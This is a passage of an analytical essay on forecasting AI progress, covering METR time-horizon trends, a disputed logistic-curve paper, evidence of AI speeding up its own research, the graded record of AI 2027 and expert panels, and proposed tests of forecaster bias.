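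OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that progress on such real work is much slower than METR's chart suggests. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating the chart would predict.

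Whether OpenAI's figures look slow depends on the success rate one chooses. Applying METR's formula to the two pairs of figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is very rough, especially at 80%, because neither group of tasks had a success rate near that level. But it shows how Naam could find little progress during the same months that the 50% horizon more than doubled.

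### What a feedback loop should look like

A steeper line is not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development. Faster growth in spending could produce one, as could a new training method. A feedback loop might also exist without making the line any steeper. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the standard equation

rate of increase = k × A^r

where A is AI capability and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is exactly 1, AI contributes to its own growth but the doubling time stays constant. If r is between 0 and 1, the doubling time gets longer. Only when r is above 1 does each doubling take less time than the one before. An r of 1.15 shortens each doubling by 10%, as in the last column of the earlier table.

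That column would become infinite after 40 months. Ord shows that such growth also requires the generation time, the time AI takes to help produce its successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If companies still need several months to train and test each new model, capability can grow very quickly but can't follow that curve for long. Evidence of strong feedback should therefore include shorter gaps between generations as well as bigger improvements.

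A feedback loop should also speed up a company's progress once AI takes over more of its research, even after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. METR looked for evidence of this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

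According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

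The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes the first year of reasoning models. This would be a second speed-up, which a single change of rate in 2024 doesn't predict. It is the best evidence so far for continuing self-acceleration, though it comes from one company and from tasks that are easy to check. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing the scores, that choice may also have exaggerated the break.

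Even these data could fit one more jump followed by steady growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small difference compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

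## A logistic curve fitted to AI time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's chart, which METR itself doesn't do, and concluded that the absolute gains had already peaked. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The time horizons of newer AI models soon rose far above their curve.

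### One curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models by release date. METR had classed these models as the best of their time, and they ranged from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point of the best fit was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of its own logistic fit was far in the future.

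The paper's text doesn't give the curve's ceiling, but the ceiling is twice the curve's height at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's estimates on its old tasks as 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025), 110 for Grok 4 (July) and 137 for GPT-5 (August). The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, so its height at the inflection point in early June was probably about 100 minutes. That implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

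### Minutes or logarithms

METR's exponential had a typical error of 18 minutes on the same data. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to raw minutes while METR fitted its line to logarithms. Their curve also has one more parameter.

The choice of scale largely determines how much each model influences the fit. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for GPT-5 and ten times too low for GPT-3.5. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's old estimates, gives GPT-3.5's horizon as 36 seconds. The GPT-5 error then counts about 600 times as much as the GPT-3.5 error if errors are measured in squared minutes, but only about 1/600 as much if they are measured in squared logarithms.

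The early models therefore barely constrained the logistic curve. To rise from about 40 minutes in December 2024 to 100 in June 2025 under a ceiling of 200, the curve has to start out doubling about every three months. Extended back to February 2019, such a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at about 0.0003 seconds, while METR estimated 2.4 seconds. The curve's value is thousands of times too low, but the error is only 0.04 minutes, so it hardly affects the fit.

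Logarithms suit these data better, because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. If GPT-5's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, its true horizon might be anywhere from about 70 to 270 minutes, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of the estimate is no more believable than one that misses it by 18 minutes.

The curve did reflect a real slowdown in the old data. From o3 to GPT-5, horizons grew fast enough to double every six and a half months, much slower than METR's 109-day doubling time for all models since 2024. But the two models came out less than four months apart, and METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

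### The missing model and the later ones

When the preprint came out, METR had already published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 4 hours 50 minutes on the old tasks. Even if the logistic curve had already reached a ceiling of 200 minutes, it would have been almost 90 minutes too low. The square of that error is about 19 times the sum of the squared errors for all 15 models in the fit, so including Opus 4.5 would have raised the ceiling considerably.

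The Opus 4.5 figure was uncertain. If it was off by a factor of two, the true value could be below 200 minutes. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum discussion of the estimate, also notes that the 80% horizon had stayed at around half an hour since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Still, a fit that one uncertain measurement can overturn is poor evidence that growth has passed its inflection point.

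METR changed its tasks, so comparing the ceiling with later models' horizons requires an adjustment. If the new tasks raised the ceiling by as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be about 310 minutes, or just over five hours.

| Models | METR's estimate | Multiple of the adjusted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes (about 3 to 11 hours, if the error is a factor of two) | 1.0 |
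| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | At least 3.1 |
| Leading models in November 2026 | About a work week | About 8 |

The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on METR's November update and gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its earlier tasks unreliable, so the exact multiples mean little, but a ceiling near five hours is no longer credible.

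In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation declared that the paper was effectively debunked on the day it appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that day. This was a little hasty, since the low end of the range for Anthropic's model, Opus 4.6, is about equal to the adjusted ceiling. The foundation also wrongly blamed "exponential blindness". Ge and colleagues expected the growth rate to fall too soon, as the IEA did with solar power, but they didn't miscalculate what a growth rate adds up to.

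### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

The second model in the paper is more interesting, because it gives a reason for growth to slow. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two parts:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

"Base" is the capability that comes from larger models and better data, and "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds, which is zero for models without such training. Both terms follow their own logistic curves over time, and c and g are constants. Ge and colleagues fitted this statistical model to the AI systems' successes and failures on METR's tasks.

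They estimated that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models improved quickly until scaling them up became too expensive. Total progress still looked exponential because reasoning began to produce gains as those from base models slowed.

The June 2026 date was more than six months after the last data point. It depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning follows a logistic curve, because early data can't show whether growth has a ceiling.

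The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar projections until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours gives about nine hours by then, but METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more that spring, so both projections were too low. If base capability had mostly levelled off by June, the two-part model's eventual ceiling would be about twice its June value, which is probably under 20 hours, or about half a work week.

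Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for the two parts. The typical error was 54 minutes, compared with 14 for the logistic version. They took this as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible within their model. But the two-part exponential model includes a single exponential as a special case, with g close to zero, and its error was still three times that of METR's exponential. The two-part logistic model also did worse than the single logistic curve. Apart from the effect of prior assumptions, a more flexible model can't fit worse by the measure used to fit it. These gaps must therefore come mainly from differences in how Ge and colleagues and METR fitted the models, so they are weak evidence about the shape of growth.

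### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that arrive one after another. They multiply n logistic curves whose inflection points are a distance a apart, where a is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − na), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The result has three phases:

- Before x = 0, f grows almost exponentially, at a rate of n.
- Between 0 and na, f is roughly exp[−(a/2)(n − x/a)²]. Its growth rate is therefore about n − x/a, which falls steadily from n to zero.
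- After na, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple.

One passage in the paper describes the middle phase as growth like e^(x²), which would be superexponential, but the exponent should have a minus sign. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each logistic factor's growth rate falls from the start, so the product's growth rate can only fall, and the theorem can't explain why time horizons sped up in 2024. The total in an epidemic is instead a sum of several outbreaks, and its growth rate can rise for a while.

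The fitted model can, because its second factor includes a 1. A factor of the form 1 + g × logistic stays near 1 until the new technique arrives, then climbs to 1 + g. The table compares three plain logistic factors with three factors of this form, each of which eventually multiplies the total by 100. The inflection points are at times 4, 8 and 12, and the growth rates are continuous rates per period.

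| Time | Growth with plain logistic factors | Growth with factors that start near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298% | 66% |
| 4 | 248% | 115% |
| 8 | 150% | 114% |
| 12 | 52% | 51% |
| 16 | 2% | 2% |

In the last column, growth speeds up and then holds steady as one technique takes over from another. Growth collapses only because there is no fourth technique. If a fourth had its inflection point at time 16, growth at time 12 would still be 114%. A series of S-curves can therefore look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving on time. The theorem predicts a plateau because it assumes the supply of techniques runs out.

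### The conference version

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the work as a position paper. The preprint's title is phrased as a question about whether capabilities are increasing exponentially and includes the words "a competing hypothesis". The conference version, *Position*, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract makes the same claims, including that the inflection point has already passed, and mentions no newer data. It also calls for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

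The paper's title doesn't quite match its stated aim. If a logistic curve fit the data as well as an exponential one, exponential forecasts would be fragile, but growth could still be exponential.

### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections. He thinks forecasters should preferably work out what drives a trend. If they can't, he recommends assuming that it will last about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb he calls Lindy's law.

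He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, though he wonders what that assumption means for AI.

The figure follows if the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is seven years old will reach a total age of T only if that share is at most 7/T, so

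chance of lasting to age T = 7/T

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of reaching age nine, and so a 22% chance of ending within two years. The chance of reaching 14 is one half, so the median forecast is another seven years. Alexander says the trend should last that long "on average", but seven years is only the median, and the mean is infinite.

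A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 has a mean of seven more years. The chance of lasting two more years is then (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. The median falls to 2.9 more years. "About as long again" could describe either version.

The start date matters even more. Alexander says that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and Epoch AI found strong evidence of such a change when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In the spring of 2026, the faster trend was less than two years old, so under his rule, it had more than a 50% chance of changing within two years. That change could also be another speed-up, so the 22% calculated from the 2019 start date is the chance of any change, not just a plateau.

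The rule also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it ages. With an exponent of 1, the chance that it ends within a year is about 1 divided by its age in years, which is about 14% at seven years and 7% at 14. That assumption is wrong for a process that uses up something finite, as an epidemic uses up people who can still be infected, and AI spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

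Alexander's examples don't test the rule, because he chose them to show forecasters predicting an end too early. Internet traffic had been doubling about every 112 days for two years when that growth ended in early 1997, though the rule would have predicted a median of two more years. A proper test would need a large set of trends chosen without knowing how long they lasted.

### Whether another technique arrives

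Ge and colleagues were right that METR's data couldn't exclude a plateau. Moss found that an S-curve still fitted about as well as exponential growth when he included Opus 4.5 and later models. His curve capped ability rather than minutes, so the data still allow a plateau much higher than the one that failed.

Their point about breakthroughs also holds. Alexander describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. It stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next generation. A forecaster who extended the whole trend would have been right several times but would then have greatly overestimated later speeds.

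But their model doesn't define in advance what counts as a breakthrough. It allows two explanations for the growth in 2026: reasoning could have had more room to improve than they estimated, or a newer technique could have taken over. To make the account testable, they would have to say beforehand which techniques count as new and how far the existing ones can go. The paper also gives both inflection dates to the day, without an uncertainty range for either.

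## The record of AI forecasts

The ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted proved too low within months, but one failed curve doesn't show which way AI forecasts usually miss. Among forecasts with a date and a checkable outcome, those by broad expert panels have mostly underestimated progress, while the best-known scenario of very rapid progress has so far overestimated it.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict measurable outcomes. The table gives three of its results. The second row covers LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming, and the third covers METR's time horizons.

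| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Made in 2022: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Best programming score in 2026 | Made in late 2025: 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Made in April–May 2026: 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

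The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later compared their answers with what happened. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In the programming survey, the median expert did not expect AI to score 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so the miss amounted to three problems. The experts had expected AI to solve two by then, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

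The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. Someone who instead added 1.5 hours every four months would have forecast 4.6 hours, so failing to compound can't explain the whole gap.

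The experts' longer forecasts suggest they expected a slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030, horizons would need to double only about every three years. This looks like the trend damping that Harvey and Reimers found in the laboratory, but medians for different questions don't have to fit together, and some experts may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks.

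By 8 May, only the public's forecast for 2026 was too low. The other two are probably now too low as well, because METR's estimate of the best 50% horizon has since risen from at least 16 hours to about a work week.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. They gave each of 15 numerical predictions a pace, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast.

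| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the group drew the wrong curve on a graph it shared in 2025. Actual time horizons kept up with a typical curve from the group's model but fell behind the curve on the graph.

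Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline estimate was that the world was moving at about 65% of their scenario's pace, taking about 18 months to get as far as the scenario does in 12. The figure depends on how they weighted the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they sensibly averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting all 15 equally would have made the scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

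In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. If progress continued at 75%, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. But they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the clearest misses. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from the change in what they graded. (They dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power too, and most of those had been on pace.)

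The scenario was also faster than its main authors expected. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the time the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Both men should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

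### Superexponential growth in the AI Futures model

At the end of 2025, the group replaced the model behind the scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The new model forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did.

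One parameter, d, sets how long each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + d + d² + …) = T / (1 − d)

provided that d is below 1. With d = 0.9 and a first doubling of four months, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. However many doublings there are, they all fit within 4/0.1 = 40 months. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and if d is above 1, it slows down.

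| Doublings | Total growth | Months if d = 0.9 | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 26 | 40 | 64 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 35 | 80 | 229 |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 38 | 120 | 658 |

In the actual model, d applies to increases in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect is probably so large because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the growth of computing power to slow, which would make later doublings take even longer in calendar time.

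Moss found that exponential and superexponential curves fitted METR's measurements about equally well, so forecasters have to choose a value of d mainly by argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the usual argument for a value below 1. An AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes could work on a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. For the horizon to become infinite, the doublings have to get easier at some point. Redwood makes this argument about software tasks that are easy to check. Where an AI sometimes makes a mistake that it can't undo, its chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer, so its horizon stays finite and the case for d below 1 is weaker.

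An earlier forecast also went wrong because of one growth rate. In 2020, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, based partly on how quickly algorithms were improving. Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, puts her assumed rate at 30% a year and the true rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

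In an online discussion in spring 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that if the trend in horizons was already accelerating, this would be clear by the summer, and he would then shorten his timelines. By August he had lengthened them instead, and the horizons of the leading models had grown more slowly since April than METR's trend since 2024. In April 2026 he decided that the fast trend had continued after all. One summer was too short for the test, since even a year of METR's measurements isn't enough to distinguish a constant growth rate from a large speed-up.

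Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have given most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of their method, they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

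This is much less sensitive to assumptions about acceleration, but nobody knows today's uplift very well. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

### Revisions in both directions

The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI would be as likely as not to have arrived.

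| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Until early 2025, Lifland steadily moved his forecasts to earlier dates. In 2022, for example, he changed his forecast because he had badly underestimated progress on two of the tests in FRI's tournament. Both men then moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones again in 2026. The August 2026 forecasts gave slightly earlier dates still, and the AI Futures Project had not listed another update by 24 November.

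In the April revision explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

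That was probably not the main reason. Lifland moved his date just as far, and the update doesn't mention a similar cut by him. Both also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), after METR changed its tasks and measured several new models. If horizons grow exponentially from 1.5 hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings a three-year horizon forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward another six. Part of the change in doubling time came from METR's new tasks rather than from better AI.

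Opinion outside the group seems to have responded more to single results. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a wave of pessimism in October 2025 that reversed within two months, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, for instance, went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them a "powerful alien tool". Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its rate since late 2024.

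Some of this reaction was justified. Wiblin suggests that the models' error rate had fallen enough to make delegating a well-specified task quicker than doing it oneself. A steady trend can cross a threshold like that, and a programmer who notices should change her mind about how useful AI is, though she has much less reason to revise her view of how fast it is improving.

Larger groups have changed their forecasts more slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that scores Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. The post also claims that experts' median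 forecast fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. This comparison seems to mix different groups, since the survey of AI researchers in the same table has a median of 2040.

FRI's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Much of the gap may come from definitions. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. FRI also asks when most of the panel will agree that this has happened, which is a harder question to interpret. FRI revised the report in *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how it presented another question of this kind.

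### Test scores and economic effects

A forecaster can overestimate test scores and underestimate revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
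| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate, though some were too high and others too low. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so later participants knew that some scores had already jumped. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

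Exponential growth bias can't explain much of the revenue error, because the forecast covered only one year and participants mostly seem to have multiplied by a yearly growth factor. The survey's starting figure was out of date (the true one was about $6.4 billion), which accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the error. Underestimated growth accounts for another factor of 1.4, since revenue rose 4.8-fold and the median forecast implied 3.4-fold.

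Cotra made the same pair of errors. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she overestimated almost every test score for 2025 but underestimated revenue, which she expected to be $17 billion. For the end of 2026, she predicted revenue of $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. In July, Wiblin estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion, though that assumes very fast growth will continue.

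Her predictions about capabilities for 2026 have been too low. She had expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought this was clearly too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, with perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. But she had given AI a 20% chance of being able to organise a 100-guest wedding by the end of the year, and in August that was still far off.

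Revenue forecasts have been too high as well. The scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* found it right about test scores but too optimistic about revenue. He had sketched about $100 billion a year, and the most generous count in March 2026 was $60 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than doubled by May, to $47 billion, so someone grading the essay a few months later might have reached a different verdict.

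Revenue is also only one economic effect. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue but overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. The overestimate came mostly from its authors lowering their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. Valuation had also been behind the scenario, but one of the graders said in a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend again.

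### Which forecasts people check and remember

Reviews done before a forecast's deadline are biased toward finding that the forecast was too low. If an expert predicts a record of 3.4 hours by December and a model exceeds that in May, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't tell whether a forecast was too high until the year is over. FRI's two most recent results and Cotra's August review have this problem. The olympiad forecast and the 2025 survey don't, because their deadlines had passed.

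The people who answer such surveys aren't typical either. Most of Epoch's 421 forecasters came through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. A less enthusiastic group would probably have underestimated revenue by even more. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

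Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 is the best example of a forecast that is famous because it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, but it also lists several errors. For example, he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened earlier, in 2022. The essay is good evidence of his skill but weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because few people go back to essays that failed.

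The State of AI Report avoids this problem by making and grading predictions every year. In 2023 it predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this prediction a miss, though later events made that verdict out of date. A near-term forecast can therefore be recorded as too high even if the trend behind it was right.

Some of the boldest forecasts haven't reached their deadlines, so counts of forecasts that were too high don't include them yet. For example, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

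## Tests that show which error dominates

Counting how many AI forecasts were too high or too low doesn't show why they missed. A forecast can be too low because the forecaster compounded badly, because she expected growth to fade, or because something happened that nobody could have foreseen. Separating these takes more than a list of predictions. The tests below start with one that needs a single survey and end with one that needs long records of people changing their minds. (Epoch AI's comparison of curves is a test of the trend in AI capability, not of the people forecasting it.)

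### Asking for the rate, its duration and the level

The cheapest test asks the same person three things: how fast a quantity will grow next year, how long that rate will last and what will follow it, and what level the quantity will reach in five years. The researcher then compounds the person's own growth rates and compares the result with the level she gave. Her total error splits into two factors:

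level forecast / outcome = (level forecast / level her rates imply) × (level her rates imply / outcome)

The first factor measures compounding, and the researcher can calculate it on the day of the survey. If it is below 1, the respondent has exponential growth bias. The second factor can be calculated only once the outcome is known. It is above 1 if she expected more growth than occurred, and below 1 if she expected less.

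In an invented example, a quantity stands at 100 after growing by 50% in a year. It then grows by 50% a year for three more years and by 10% a year for the next two, reaching 408.

| Person | Growth expected | Level forecast | Level implied | Compounding factor | Persistence factor | Forecast / outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for five years | 350 | 759 | 0.46 | 1.86 | 0.86 |
| B | 50% for five years | 760 | 759 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
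| C | 50% for two years, then 10% | 300 | 299 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| D | 50% for two years, then 10% | 230 | 299 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

A survey that asked only for the level would rank A first, despite her two large errors. It would also class both C and D as too cautious, although D has trouble with arithmetic too.

The second factor is weaker evidence than the first. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true persistence, so B may just have been unlucky. Researchers would need her forecasts for many different quantities before concluding that she over-extrapolates.

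The wording of the questions also matters, because asking for averages can make someone who compounds correctly seem to overestimate compounding. Someone who thinks that growth will be either 20% or 80% a year, with equal probability, expects 50% on average. Growth of 50% a year would turn 100 into 759 after five years, but her average forecast for that level is 1,069, because the fast case compounds to so much more. Asking for medians (values that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of) mostly avoids this.

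For AI, a survey could ask what the current doubling time of METR's time horizons is, when it will change and to what, and what the longest horizon will be at the end of 2028.

### Comparing errors with revisions

Anyone who has forecast the same thing twice and then seen the outcome has supplied the data for another test. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a way to test whether forecasters use all the available information. It comes down to a regression:

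outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

The left side is the forecast error and the bracket on the right is the revision. If a forecaster uses her information well, she can't predict her own errors, so b is zero. A positive b means she underreacts, so after she raises her forecast, the outcome tends to be above the new forecast. A negative b means she overreacts and tends to revise her forecast too far.

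These invented numbers are one person's forecasts of yearly growth, in per cent.

| Old forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 46 | +10 | −4 |
| 40 | 60 | 49 | +20 | −11 |
| 50 | 40 | 46 | −10 | +6 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 | −20 | +9 |

The slope is −0.5, so on average her revisions should have been half as large. If the slope had been +0.5, they should have been 50% larger. Her average error is zero, so a check for general optimism or pessimism would have found nothing wrong.

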